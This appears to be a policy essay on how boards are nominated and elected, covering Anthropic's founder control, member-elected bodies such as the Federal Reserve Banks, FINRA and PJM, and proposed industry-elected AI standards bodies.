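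Staggered terms weaken cumulative voting because fewer seats are open at once. If Anthropic's three ordinary seats come up in different years, *n* is one and the threshold rises to half, as in an ordinary election. Shrinking the board has a similar effect. Cumulative voting also works only if the minority agrees on a candidate. If the outsiders split their 1,161 votes evenly between two candidates, each would get about 580, and the founders would take all three seats.

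Founders are unlikely to adopt any of these methods once they control a company. Changing the charter ordinarily requires shareholder approval, so founders who would lose a seat could vote the change down. Investors have more influence before a listing, when the founders still need their money, although Anthropic had far more demand for its shares than it could meet. Italy avoided this problem by requiring list voting by law. US exchanges could make a minority seat a condition of listing.

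### Protecting a mission or protecting the founders

Founders argue that investors who can replace directors will punish them for decisions that cost money now and help people who own no shares. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the law professor Stavros Gadinis gives Twitter as an example. Even if its directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to run the platform, his offer was so high that their duty to shareholders would have required them to sell. At a company whose founders have most of the votes, a buyer cannot take over the company by replacing the directors.

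Anthropic can point to decisions that cost it money. According to its prospectus, it held back its most capable model until it had satisfactory safeguards, and it chose not to build image and video generators to save computing power for research and safety. Its founders have pledged 80% of their Anthropic stock to charity, which reduces what they would gain from a reckless release. They would also bear some of the financial loss from a bad decision. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, worry about mission guardians who are not accountable to investors and do not share their incentives. Anthropic's founders each hold about $20 billion of stock, so they at least have incentives that align with investors'.

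Critics reply that control protects whatever the founders want, which may not be caution. *Berkeley Law professor* (Gadinis, 2026) contrasts Anthropic's prospectus with SpaceX's, which described Grok's "Unhinged" voice mode as a way to give users more flexibility. Musk controls SpaceX more firmly than any one founder controls Anthropic. Both companies have founder control, so it cannot explain the difference in their products.

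Investors are sometimes the more cautious side. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. Shareholder activists had tried for years to raise such issues at its annual meetings, and the company had resisted them. An outside director might not have prevented the harm, but Meta's other shareholders could not elect one without Zuckerberg's votes.

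The finance professor Aswath Damodaran calls Anthropic's design "deviously self-serving" and thinks its shares should sell at a much larger discount. That discount would compensate investors for having no control, but not anyone else harmed by a mistake that investors could not correct.

The founders' judgment may also get worse with time. Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste found that companies with unequal voting rights tend to be worth more than similar companies when they list, but that the advantage fades within six to nine years. This finding is about value to shareholders, so it is only indirect evidence about safety. It suggests a compromise in which founders keep control for, say, seven years and then need the other shareholders' approval to extend it, a time limit that Anthropic's arrangement doesn't have.

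The most useful evidence would come from decisions where the founders and other shareholders disagree. If outside Class A holders voted for a faster release and the founders used the Class F share to stop them, that would support the founders' case. If outside holders backed a safety expert for the board and the founders defeated her, that would support the critics. The overall result wouldn't show these disagreements, because the founders' side always wins, but Anthropic could reveal them by publishing the Class A result without the founders' personal shares.

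A decision is weaker evidence when the company gives up little by making it. A company that postpones a product for a month while it is growing quickly may be protecting its reputation with business customers. Holding back a product that rivals are already selling would be better evidence, especially if the company needed the revenue. Even a long record without accidents would be hard to interpret unless outsiders could check it. Gadinis notes that in five decades of corporate scandals, from Equity Funding to FTX, insiders knew about the failure well before anyone else.

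## Boards elected by member firms

Scattered shareholders rarely nominate anyone, partly because each has little at stake. Member firms have more reason to take part in electing their organisation's board. The organisation's decisions can cost each firm millions, and many firms employ people to follow its work. But the organisation is often supposed to oversee these same firms, so high turnout is not always a good sign.

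The table covers five American examples.

| Board | Who votes, and with what weight | Who nominates | How an outsider gets on the ballot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve Banks (six of nine seats) | Member banks in three size groups, one vote each within the group | Any bank in the group | One bank nominates them |
| FINRA (seven seats) | Brokerage firms in three size groups, one vote each within the group | A committee of the board | Signatures from 3% of the firms in the group |
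| Stock exchanges (seats for trading firms, typical rules) | Trading firms, usually one vote each | A nominating committee | Signatures from 10% of the firms |
| Federal Home Loan Banks (independent seats) | Member lenders, by the stock they must hold, up to a cap | The bank's board, after consulting an advisory council | They apply to the bank's board |
| PJM (all nine voting seats) | Member companies in five sectors of equal weight | A committee of five members' representatives and three board members | They send the committee their name |

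### The Federal Reserve Banks

The 12 regional Federal Reserve Banks lend to commercial banks and supervise many of them on behalf of the Board of Governors in Washington. Commercial banks that join the system must buy stock in their regional Reserve Bank. These member banks elect six of its nine directors. The three Class A directors represent the banks and are usually bankers. The three Class B directors are supposed to represent the public, even though banks elect them. The Board of Governors appoints the remaining three, who are called Class C directors.

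The Federal Reserve Act requires the Board of Governors to sort each district's member banks into three groups by size. Each group elects one Class A and one Class B director. When Congress passed the act in 1913, many Americans feared that a few New York banks controlled the country's credit. The grouping prevents the largest banks, or the far more numerous small ones, from choosing all of these directors. If one holding company owns several member banks in a district, only one of them can vote.

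Any bank can nominate one candidate for each of its group's two seats, and the banks rank the candidates in order of preference. Even so, many of these elections have only one candidate. One likely reason is that directors have no say in how the Reserve Bank supervises a particular bank, so a bank that dislikes the only candidate has little to gain by finding another.

Directors helped choose the Reserve Bank's president, whose staff supervised the banks that had elected those directors. This arrangement looked worse after the 2008 financial crisis. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan, was a Class A director of the New York Reserve Bank when it helped finance JPMorgan's purchase of Bear Stearns, a failing rival. Congress's audit office, the GAO, reported in 2011 that it had found no evidence that directors took part directly in emergency loan decisions, but that their ties to borrowers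 could make the system look biased.

In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act took away Class A directors' vote on a Federal Reserve Bank's president. Class B and Class C directors now choose the president, and the Board of Governors must approve their choice. Member banks used to elect six of the nine directors who voted, and they still elect three of the remaining six. The reform did not change who nominates Class B directors. It relies on their personal independence, since they cannot work for a bank or sit on a bank's board.

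Centrally appointed directors can also have conflicts of interest. Stephen Friedman, who chaired the New York Fed's board during the financial crisis, was a Class C director, appointed by the Federal Reserve Board. He also sat on the board of Goldman Sachs and owned its stock when the firm became a bank holding company supervised by the Federal Reserve. He resigned from the New York Fed's board in May 2009 after newspapers reported on his holdings.

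### FINRA and the stock exchanges

FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, writes and enforces rules for US brokerage firms under the SEC's supervision. Its predecessor, the NASD, also owned the Nasdaq stock market. In 1994 finance professors William Christie and Paul Schultz noticed that dealers on Nasdaq almost never quoted certain stocks in odd eighths of a dollar. By avoiding those prices, the dealers kept a wide gap between what they paid investors for shares and what they charged for them.

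The SEC concluded in 1996 that dealers had too much influence over the NASD and that it had failed to police them. The NASD agreed to give people from outside the industry at least half the seats on its board. FINRA, which replaced the NASD in 2007, must have more public members than industry members on its board.

Brokerage firms elect seven of the industry governors on FINRA's board. Small firms (up to 150 registered staff) elect three, mid-sized firms elect one, and large firms (at least 500) elect three. The NASD, FINRA's predecessor, had let every firm vote for the whole elected board, so the more numerous small firms could outvote the rest. Small firms gave up that power in the 2007 merger that created FINRA, when the NASD offered every firm $35,000.

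A candidate whom FINRA's nominating committee does not nominate can get on the ballot with signatures from 3% of the firms entitled to vote for the seat. That is roughly 90 firms for a small-firm seat and about five for a large-firm seat. Candidates have used petitions for small-firm seats several times. Small firms often complain that rules written for large firms cost them too much, which gives their candidates an issue to campaign on.

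FINRA's board appoints its own public governors, who are meant to protect investors. This group is therefore largely self-perpetuating, and neither investors nor brokerage firms can nominate anyone to it by petition.

Stock exchanges also regulate the firms that trade on them. US law requires an exchange to give those firms "fair representation" in choosing its directors, and at least one director must represent investors and listed companies. For many years the trading firms owned the exchanges and had much more than fair representation. In 2003 the New York Stock Exchange disclosed that it owed its chairman, Richard Grasso, $139.5 million. The directors who had approved his pay included the heads of firms he regulated. Grasso resigned, and the exchange replaced its board with one independent of those firms.

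Today most large exchanges belong to listed companies, and the SEC has accepted rules that let trading firms choose as few as 20% of an exchange's directors. A committee typically names one candidate for each of these seats. The exchange holds a vote only if another candidate submits a valid petition.

A petition to nominate a candidate usually needs signatures from 10% of the trading firms. Some exchanges, including the New York Stock Exchange, also bar any firm and its affiliates from supplying more than half of the required signatures. For example, a candidate at an exchange with 60 member firms needs six signatures. A trading group that owns six of those firms could nominate a candidate alone if there were no limit, but under the limit it can supply only three signatures and must persuade three other firms to sign. Several exchanges also limit votes, ignoring any from one group of affiliates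 beyond 20% of those cast for a candidate.

### The Federal Home Loan Banks

The 11 Federal Home Loan Banks are regional cooperatives that lend to the banks, credit unions and insurers that own them. Until 2008 their regulator appointed some directors to represent the public, but it sometimes left many of those seats empty. Congress then had the members elect every director. It reserved at least two-fifths of each board for independent directors, who cannot work for a member or for the Home Loan Bank. At least two of each board's independent directors must have spent more than four years representing consumers or communities on matters such as housing and credit.

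Anyone can apply for an independent seat, but the bank's board chooses the nominees. It must first consult an advisory council, which it appoints largely from organisations that build or promote affordable housing. The council cannot veto or add nominees.

If there are no more nominees than seats, each nominee still needs at least 20% of all the votes that members could have cast, so the result depends partly on turnout. If members cast 30% of the possible votes, a nominee needs two-thirds of them, and if they cast only 15%, no nominee can win. Members can therefore reject a nominee by not voting, although a nominee can also win when four-fifths of the possible votes go uncast.

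A member's votes depend on how much stock it must hold in the bank, and that requirement rises with the member's size and borrowing. To keep the biggest members from dominating, the law caps each member's votes at the average stock requirement for members in its state.

### How PJM counts votes

PJM Interconnection runs the high-voltage electricity grid for 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, DC, but owns no power stations or lines. It plans new transmission lines and holds the auctions that set much of what generators earn. Its members, which are companies that produce, move, sell or use electricity, elect nine board members, whom PJM calls managers. The chief executive also sits on the board but has no vote.

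Members vote in five sectors: transmission owners, generation owners, electric distributors, end-use customers (mostly large industrial users and consumer advocates) and other suppliers. Blumsack (2026), in *Comments Based on Research from the RTO Governance Research Network*, explains how the count works for ordinary proposals. If *f* is the fraction of a sector's votes in favour, a proposal passes when

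*f*₁ + *f*₂ + *f*₃ + *f*₄ + *f*₅ > 3.335

The threshold is about two-thirds of the highest possible total, which is five. Two sectors that unanimously oppose a proposal can always block it, because the other three can contribute only three points. If one sector is unanimously opposed, the other four need an average of more than 83% in favour.

The "other suppliers" sector has about two-thirds of the voting members but only a fifth of the voting weight. A proposal that only this sector supports scores at most one point and fails, even though most members want it. If only this sector opposes a proposal, it can pass with four points and the support of a third of the members.

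Low turnout makes individual votes count for even more, because members who stay away or abstain drop out of the calculation. PJM's *Supplemental Voting Results* (2025) shows that 11 of 15 eligible transmission owners, 15 of 29 end-use customers and 30 of 110 generation owners attended for a procedural vote on 13 May 2025, or 36% of the eligible members in those three sectors. Ten end-use customers voted yes and three voted no, so ten firms supplied 0.769 points, or 15% of the highest possible total.

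According to research that Blumsack cites, about 60% of eligible members did not cast a single vote over 13 years in the Members Committee, PJM's highest membership body, even though they are firms in the same industry. Following PJM's work takes staff and technical knowledge, which a small trading company may not find worth paying for.

### Who picks PJM's candidates

An eight-person nominating committee looks for candidates for PJM's board. Each of PJM's five member sectors elects one representative to the committee every year, and the other three are sitting board members, one of whom chairs the committee without a vote. The sector representatives hold five of the seven votes, so PJM's executives and board can't outvote them. This makes nomination largely independent of PJM itself, but not of the companies whose markets PJM runs.

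Under its charter, which PJM publishes, the committee names one candidate for each open seat and tells members who the candidates are at least 30 days before the annual meeting. A recruitment firm helps with the search. Outsiders can suggest people to the firm, but the committee decides whether to use their suggestions.

Members vote by secret ballot and have said they don't want even PJM to see how each company voted (Greening, 2025, *2025 Board of Managers Election*). Secrecy protects companies that depend on PJM's goodwill, but it also makes it harder for governors and consumers to find out which companies voted for or against a manager.

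### Members reject the chair

In October 2024 the committee began considering whether to renominate Mark Takahashi, the board's chair, and Terry Blackwell, who had joined in 2015. Members had re-elected both in 2022. Both wanted another three-year term, and the committee nominated them again. After a national search, it nominated Matthew Nelson, a former chair of Massachusetts' utility regulator, for the seat of a retiring board member. Asthana (2025), then PJM's chief executive, announced the three nominees in April.

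PJM members elected Nelson on 12 May 2025, but neither Takahashi nor Blackwell received enough sector-weighted votes to win, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Members Elect New Board Member; Two Seats Unfilled*. Both ran unopposed. Members later voted against reconsidering Blackwell's defeat, according to RTO Insider's *PJM Stakeholders Reaffirm Board Election Results*.

*Power companies shake up PJM, remove board chair* (Behr, 2025) reports that the companies were angry about how PJM had handled rising prices and possible shortages. PJM holds auctions in which it pays generators to promise to have power available in a future year. In the summer of 2024, as data centres increased demand and old coal plants closed, the auction price rose ninefold. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, demanded a limit on these payments and said the state might otherwise leave PJM.

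Generators earn more and large customers pay more when auction prices rise, so the companies that voted against the two managers may have wanted different things. Because the ballot was secret and there were no rival candidates, the result shows only that many members wanted a change. The next board would have had clearer instructions if, for example, a manager who favoured price limits had run against one who opposed them.

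The vote also shows that electors can have real power even when they cannot nominate candidates. They rejected two experienced managers in one afternoon, but the same committee, with the same five sector representatives, then looked for replacements.

### Governors ask to choose two managers

PJM needed more time to fill the two seats than its operating agreement allowed. In *Order Granting Waiver Request* (2025), FERC, the federal regulator that oversees PJM, gave it until 25 September. PJM told FERC that seven managers could run the organisation in the meantime.

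On 16 July nine governors from both parties asked to meet the nominating committee and present their own slate for the vacancies. Cape Gazette's *Governors advocate for increased power grid representation* reports that they wanted both seats reserved for candidates the states proposed together. Shapiro and Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, backed two former FERC members, Mark Christie and Allison Clements, according to a newsletter by Advanced Energy United, a trade group. Christie chaired FERC when it gave PJM the extra time.

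Mills (2025), who had succeeded Takahashi as the board's chair, answered the governors on 18 July. Three days later the nominating committee told them that changing the process would require a vote of PJM's members and FERC's approval. In the meantime, PJM (2025) invited the states to address the members and, as anyone could, to send names to the recruitment firm. The committee was already interviewing finalists in person. On Friday 25 July its chair, Johnson (2025), gave the states until five o'clock on Monday.

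The committee nominated Le Xie and Robert Ethier, who had worked for New England's grid operator, rather than Christie or Clements. Members elected both nominees on 25 September, "overwhelmingly" according to RTO Insider's *PJM Members Confirm 2 Board Nominees; States Call for Governance Overhaul*.

The governors had more political power than almost any other outsider could have, but they could not use it to put a candidate on the ballot. PJM's rules gave them no right to nominate, and the companies that could change those rules had no reason to share control.

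A day after the election, several governors announced the PJM Governors' Collaborative to seek more say for states and consumers. It proposed following the example of New England's grid operator, where the states weigh in on board nominations, Latitude Media reports. Nelson had sat on that operator's joint nominating committee as a state regulator from 2019 to 2022.

### The fight over nomination in 2026

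PJM's next elections were quiet. PJM (2026) announced that members had re-elected one manager and elected two new ones in May 2026. Mills had left the board to become chief executive, and PJM again asked FERC for more time to fill a seat. In August, Mills (2026) announced one nominee, the former energy executive Janet Dietrich, and members elected her on 24 September.

From May 2025 to September 2026, the committee nominated nine candidates, one for each opening. Members elected seven and rejected two, and they never had a choice between two candidates for the same seat.

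At a conference in July 2026, FERC's chair, Laura Swett, said that PJM faced a "grave legitimacy crisis" and gave it until the end of September to agree on reforms, according to Utility Dive's *FERC will impose reforms if PJM fails to adopt changes by September* (2026). Speakers criticised member firms' power to dismiss managers. FERC commissioner David LaCerte thought managers were so afraid of losing their seats that they no longer used powers they already had.

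In August, PJM's executives responded with their own plan, the *FERC Mediation Term Sheet* (2026). It proposed adding people appointed by the states to the nominating committee, making most member votes advisory, and extending managers' terms from three years to nine, with no second term. Only one seat would come up each year, so members would need five annual elections to replace a majority of the board, compared with two under three-year terms. Managers would also have less reason to please anyone, because they could not stand again.

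Under the plan, the board and members would evaluate each manager every three years, but PJM did not specify what would follow a bad evaluation. If managers expected to have to resign, the plan would have given them little security. If nothing followed, members would have to keep a poor manager for up to nine years, which makes it more important who nominates managers.

Some large members supported much of this. American Electric Power, a utility that was considering leaving PJM, favoured advisory votes and a bigger role for states. But on 30 September members considered three plans and approved only the one that a group of member companies had written. Neither PJM's plan nor one from consumer advocates got even a simple majority, according to Willis's *Josh Shapiro Wants Politicians' Hands on the Grid*, an article from a gas industry newsletter that sides with the companies. *A "Grave Legitimacy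 Crisis" at PJM* (Altenburg, 2026) reports that PJM told FERC the states found the result unsatisfactory.

Members approved the detailed rules on 18 November. Managers would serve up to three consecutive four-year terms, and the states would get one voting seat on the nominating committee. If the rest of the committee stays the same, it will have eight votes, and the companies' five representatives will still be a majority. The states' representative could question candidates and propose names, but would need at least four other votes to nominate anyone.

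Willis points out that this gives the states more of a voice than ever, and argues that companies with billions invested in the grid should have more say than governors facing re-election. Before the vote, the governors and state regulators had complained that the plan would turn "sovereign states" into "supplicants". Shapiro called the new rules self-serving. Both sides have a point about the other's motives. Governors facing an election might favour managers who keep prices too low to fund new power stations, while many of the companies profit from shortages.

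FERC now has to decide whether to accept the package. Peskoe (2026) argues in *FERC has options for modernizing PJM’s governance* that FERC has the authority to change the nominating committee. This is open to dispute because a federal appeals court ruled in 2004 that FERC could not replace the board of California's grid operator or dictate how to choose a new one. PJM's executives, who supported state appointees, saw that ruling as a reason to get the members' approval.

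Members that lose a dispute can also threaten to leave. Transmission owners have some rights to withdraw from PJM, and Blumsack notes that this threat can make it hard to adopt controversial rules. A new nominating committee would not remove the threat.

### Do directors favour the firms that elect them?

The best-known evidence comes from the Federal Reserve. In 2009 the economists Ran Duchin and Denis Sosyura reported that banks with an executive on a Reserve Bank's board were more likely than similar banks to receive government bailout money. This suggests that a seat brings useful connections or goes to people who already have them. It doesn't show that directors favoured their own banks, because the Treasury made the final decisions, and well-connected bankers may be more likely both to win a seat and to know how to apply for a bailout.

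Studies of PJM cover how members vote on market rules, not what managers do. Some conclude that the voting system protects the established companies that designed it. However, Blumsack finds that studies of Members Committee votes do not show one group winning consistently. Generators and transmission owners tend to vote together, as do distributors and large customers. Each side has blocked reforms that would have cost it money, so the result has more often been stalemate than control by one industry.

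Stalemate can still favour whoever benefits from the existing rules. It can also give the board more freedom than it seems to have, because a board that has to please two opposing camps cannot simply obey either. LaCerte argues that managers respond by avoiding decisions. He may be right, but the evidence is mostly testimony from people who were already frustrated with PJM.

A better test would compare managers' recorded votes before and after May 2025. If managers then began to fear losing their seats, those facing re-election should have become more likely to side with the members than those with two years left. Researchers could start with PJM's minutes, which record the results of the board's votes on changes to its governing documents. They would also need to know how each manager voted, which the open sessions PJM has offered to explore would show.

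### Rules that recur, and what they prevent

Several of these bodies divide voters into groups by size or business. Giving each firm one vote lets many small firms outvote the large ones, which pay most of the costs and may leave, while weighting votes by size lets a few large firms choose the whole board. Grouping voters avoids both problems, but whoever defines the groups decides how much each firm's vote counts. At PJM, a new kind of company, such as a battery developer, may end up in the "other suppliers" sector, which has a fifth of the voting weight and hundreds of unrelated firms. Blumsack suggests creating more sectors, though he doubts this alone would break up the existing alliances.

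A second common rule treats affiliated companies as one. Without it, a firm can get more influence by setting up more subsidiaries. The Federal Reserve gives a holding company one vote in each district, and exchanges limit how many signatures or votes a group can supply. PJM applies the rule in its Members Committee but not in its lower committees, where each affiliate can vote. PJM's transmission owners have more than three times as many affiliates as voting members, which helps them decide what reaches the Members Committee.

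Boards elected by member firms have usually added public seats after a scandal, as the NASD and the New York Stock Exchange did. These seats go to people who don't work for the industry, but the industry or the existing board often chooses them. Banks elect the Federal Reserve's Class B directors, FINRA's board picks its public governors, and the Federal Home Loan Banks' boards nominate their independent directors.

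Firms that a nominating committee ignores can nominate candidates by petition. Petitions help only firms that already have a vote, so an investor cannot petition to join FINRA's board, and a household that pays for PJM's electricity cannot petition to join PJM's. The percentage of firms that must sign matters less than the number. At FINRA, 3% means about 90 signatures in one group but five among large firms, and those five might all be worried about the same new rule.

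## An AI oversight board elected by firms

OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working with Anthropic and Google to create an industry standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the companies modelled it on FINRA and hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. The body would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying auditors.

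The reported plans do not specify how the body would punish a firm that broke the rules or who would nominate its board. However, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have approached two former White House advisers about becoming its chief executive, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). The companies that the body would oversee are therefore choosing its first leader.

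### How AI industry bodies fill their boards

The three best-known AI industry bodies do not provide for independent nomination of people to oversee developers.

The Frontier Model Forum is a nonprofit where developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models, share safety research and good practice. Its member firms fund it, and their representatives make up its operating board, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*. To join, a firm must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale (Frontier Model Forum's *Membership*). Charities and ordinary business customers cannot join, so they cannot choose representatives. In Frontier Model Forum's *Our purpose*, the founding companies promised an advisory board of people from varied backgrounds, but the Forum no longer mentions one when describing its governance.

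The Partnership on AI brings companies together with charities and universities. Its bylaws require equal numbers of directors from for-profit companies and from nonprofits, according to its *Transparency and Governance*. The board approves every new member organisation, and one of its committees managed the planned expansion to 18 directors, according to the Partnership's *Updated bylaws expand size and grow diversity of voices on Board*. The nonprofits have no right to nominate the directors who fill their half of the seats.

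The Agentic AI Foundation looks after shared open-source software for AI agents, and a firm's say in choosing its board depends on what it pays. The foundation's *Members* lists eight Platinum members, which each pay $350,000 or more and get a guaranteed board seat. Gold members pay $200,000 or more and can nominate a representative for election to a shared seat. Silver members can nominate people only for committees. Charities, universities and government bodies can join for free but cannot vote.

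The Gold seat comes closest to independent nomination. Gold members include JPMorgan Chase and American Express, so a bank could nominate someone whom no AI developer had picked. But that person would serve alongside eight directors from Platinum members. The foundation also oversees software projects, not what developers do with their models.

### Proposals for a self-regulatory body

Several people have proposed a stronger body, with compulsory membership and a government agency above it. Mark Thomas, then a student at Harvard Law School, suggested in April that Congress build such a body on the Frontier Model Forum. *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) proposes giving each developer a board seat and requiring the agency to approve the independent directors. Thomas expected perhaps a dozen members.

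Google adopted the idea in June. Its *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes a board of independent directors and industry representatives, without specifying how to nominate either. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published a similar plan in July. He wants a majority-independent board that includes winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, and people from industry, government and open-source projects, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Hassabis' *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* does not explain who would pick them.

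Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a version under the SEC, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Fortune (2026). A draft executive order for a federally overseen body then failed to win enough support inside the administration, so the three companies are now going ahead alone.

Only Thomas's second article, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026), goes into detail about nomination. It drops the idea of one seat per firm, because that would make the board too large and help individual firms push for rules that suit them. Developers would instead elect the industry governors, and independent governors would outnumber them by two or three. A nominating committee with an independent majority would propose new independent governors, who would need majority support from both the industry governors and the sitting independent ones. The government agency could veto the result.

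On a board with seven independent governors and five from industry, a new independent governor would need votes from four of the independents and three of the industry governors, so three industry governors could block any candidate. Thomas wants approval from both sides so that industry respects the independent governors. But this also lets companies veto their overseers, and a scientist who had publicly accused a developer of careless testing might never win approval.

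Under this plan, the sitting board would control who joined it, so nomination would not be independent. The exception is the first set of independent governors, for whom Thomas suggests that Congress either name them itself or set up a committee from industry, government and civil society to select them. The governors that committee chose could stay for a long time, since they would serve terms of more than four years and only the board could remove them.

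Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, worry about "composition drift", in which public governors gradually acquire conflicts of interest. They would reserve board seats for allied governments and public-interest groups. But they doubt that seats alone can make an industry-funded body independent, so they would also fund the writing of safety standards entirely with non-industry money and have public-interest institutions test the models. Even a well-chosen board might struggle if companies could withdraw its funding or its access to their models.

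A voluntary body might not include every large developer, because Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards. Meta did sign a White House accord in September, along with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, but the accord is not legally binding and creates no common board. Each company instead designates an independent committee of its own directors to oversee its safety audits, according to National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*. Whoever nominates a company's directors therefore also influences who sits on that committee.

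### Which firms could vote

Developers know the most about the systems, but they would be choosing their own overseer. An election also needs a rule for which companies count as developers. Thomas would start with any company that has a model trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and would let the government agency change this test, since existing members would gain from setting it themselves. Hassabis would have the oversight body set the benchmarks that define a frontier developer. If that status carried a vote, the board could change who elects it by changing a benchmark.

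Businesses that buy AI services have good reason to want an honest inspector. A bank that runs its fraud checks on a model, for example, loses money if the model fails, and it cannot test the model as thoroughly as the developer can. But customers also want powerful models soon and at a low price, and they may care less about dangers that fall mostly on other people, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon.

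Cloud and chip companies earn more when developers train and run more models, so they lose money if an overseer slows training. Thomas would fund the regulator through a levy on companies that supply computing power, so that it doesn't depend on any one developer. If these companies expect a say in return for paying, the levy would also strengthen their claim to a vote.

Institutional investors who own the whole market have the broadest interest in avoiding an AI accident, though their holdings in AI companies also give them reasons to avoid delay. Index fund managers have little reason to nominate directors at individual companies, but a single candidate search could fill a seat on an industry body that affects every developer.

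Some companies belong in several groups. Google builds models, rents out computing power and owns a large stake in Anthropic. If each group elects its own directors, Google could vote three times unless the rules limit it to one group. The Partnership on AI dealt with a smaller version of this problem by making Google and DeepMind share a seat, which alternates between them each year.

Including customers and investors makes independent nomination possible, because the body does not oversee them. But a customer that relies on one developer may still nominate whomever that developer suggests.

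### Firms and individuals as electors

Forty firms can meet in one room, and many of their staff already know each other. But their stakes can differ widely. Suppose a new testing rule would cost a developer $20 million, and electing a friendlier director would have a 10% chance of stopping it. Her election would be worth $2 million to the developer, so it would readily spend $50,000 on her campaign.

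A customer that would lose $100,000 without the rule should spend at most $10,000 to defend it. The firms with the strongest reason to nominate may therefore want the weakest oversight. Large stakes overcome apathy in these firms, but not in many of the others.

Competition between developers has the opposite effect. Thomas argues that each rule costs some firms more than others, so at least one developer will usually want strict enforcement. A developer with excellent security might nominate a demanding security expert because its rivals would have to spend more to satisfy her. The public would benefit only if her rules addressed real dangers rather than merely suiting her nominator's technology.

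### Who casts a firm's vote

The job titles at the Agentic AI Foundation give some idea of who firms send. Its chair directs developer experience at Amazon's cloud business, and the first representative of the Gold members was a vice-president of engineering at Shopify (Nalley, 2026, *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*). The foundation also lists an intellectual property lawyer from Anthropic on its board. Engineers and lawyers are sensible choices for a body that manages shared software.

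A firm's vote on a safety board could depend on who represents the firm. A bank's purchasing manager may want the cheapest supplier, its head of security may want the most thorough tests, and its government relations office may want to stay on good terms with everyone. If the rules require only that "the member" vote, the bank may leave the decision to whichever department deals with the developer most often.

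The rules could instead require the firm's independent directors to vote. Companies that signed the White House accord will aim to have their independent committees meet by 31 January 2027, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Those committees could cast the developers' votes, which would keep the decision away from executives whose bonuses depend on a launch. But where founders control the election of directors, as at Meta, the founders would still have chosen the voters.

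Thomas also proposes a standing committee of safety officers from different developers, with direct access to the regulator's board. Letting that committee nominate one candidate would make use of people who see problems early. But they would still work for the companies being overseen, and might lose their jobs or promotions for nominating a harsh critic.

### What competition law allows

The US ban on competing companies sharing directors also covers officers, but it exempts companies that are small or barely compete. Regulators also apply it when one company has different people represent it on the boards of two companies that compete with each other.

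The ban would not usually stop employees of Google and OpenAI from sitting together on a separate oversight body, because that body would not compete with either company.

Even a board seat without a vote can raise competition concerns, because an observer can hear a rival's plans. Microsoft received an observer's seat on OpenAI's board after Sam Altman returned in November 2023, and gave it up in July 2024 while competition regulators were examining the partnership. Microsoft said the seat was no longer necessary because OpenAI's new board had made enough progress. In January 2025, US regulators argued in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that companies cannot use observers to get around the ban on shared directors.

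A separate set of rules limits what competitors may tell each other. Sharing prices, launch dates or plans to buy computing power could help developers avoid competing, even without an explicit agreement. Safety information is hard to separate from this commercial information. If a test shows that an unreleased model can write dangerous computer viruses, the overseer learns about a risk from the result, but rivals who see it also learn how good the model is at programming.

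Until 2023, regulators' guidance offered some protection for surveys run by a third party if the data were more than three months old and came from at least five firms, and no firm contributed more than a quarter of any figure. Four large developers could not have met that test by themselves, and three-month-old results would be little use in deciding whether to release a model next week. The body's own staff could collect current results from each developer without sharing them with the others.

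Firms can also break competition law by how they vote. In 1980 makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring wanted to keep plastic pipes out of a widely used safety code. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against plastic, which lost by 394 votes to 390. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the steel companies were not immune from a plastic pipe maker's antitrust claim.

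An agreement among developers to delay their models would be riskier still, since it would limit what customers could buy. Hassabis wants his standards body to be able to coordinate a slowdown. Thomas proposes that Congress exempt safety coordination from competition law. Until it does, he suggests that the president use the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial preparedness, to sponsor a voluntary agreement with similar protection. An industry body without government backing would have to be much more careful.

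### An illustration with 40 firms

The following rule is an illustration that no one has proposed. Suppose an oversight body has 40 member firms. The four large firms are developers that each earn $50 billion a year from AI. The 12 medium firms are cloud companies, chip makers and smaller developers that each earn $5 billion, and the 24 small firms each earn $500 million from software built on the large developers' models.

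The firms elect a nine-seat board. Four seats are open to people from industry. The other five are public seats, reserved for people who have no job with, shares in or funding from any member firm.

| Size of firm | Number | Share of votes, one per firm | Share of votes by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 4 | 10% | 74% |
| Medium | 12 | 30% | 22% |
| Small | 24 | 60% | 4% |

With one vote per firm, the small firms could fill all nine seats if they agreed, although they earn only 4% of the revenue. With votes weighted by revenue, three of the large developers would have 55% of the votes and could fill all nine seats. The public seats would not prevent this, because the developers could pick professors who have no ties to them but already think current safety tests are strict enough.

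One compromise is to require a winner to get a majority of the firms in each of at least two of the three size classes. Neither the large firms nor the small ones could then elect a member alone. Two candidates could not both qualify for the same seat, because both would need a majority in the same class. But three large firms and seven medium ones could elect someone whom the other 30 opposed, and if three candidates each won one class, nobody would be elected.

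Suppose a nominating petition needs signatures from 10% of the members, or four firms. The four large developers could then nominate a candidate on their own, and so could any four small firms.

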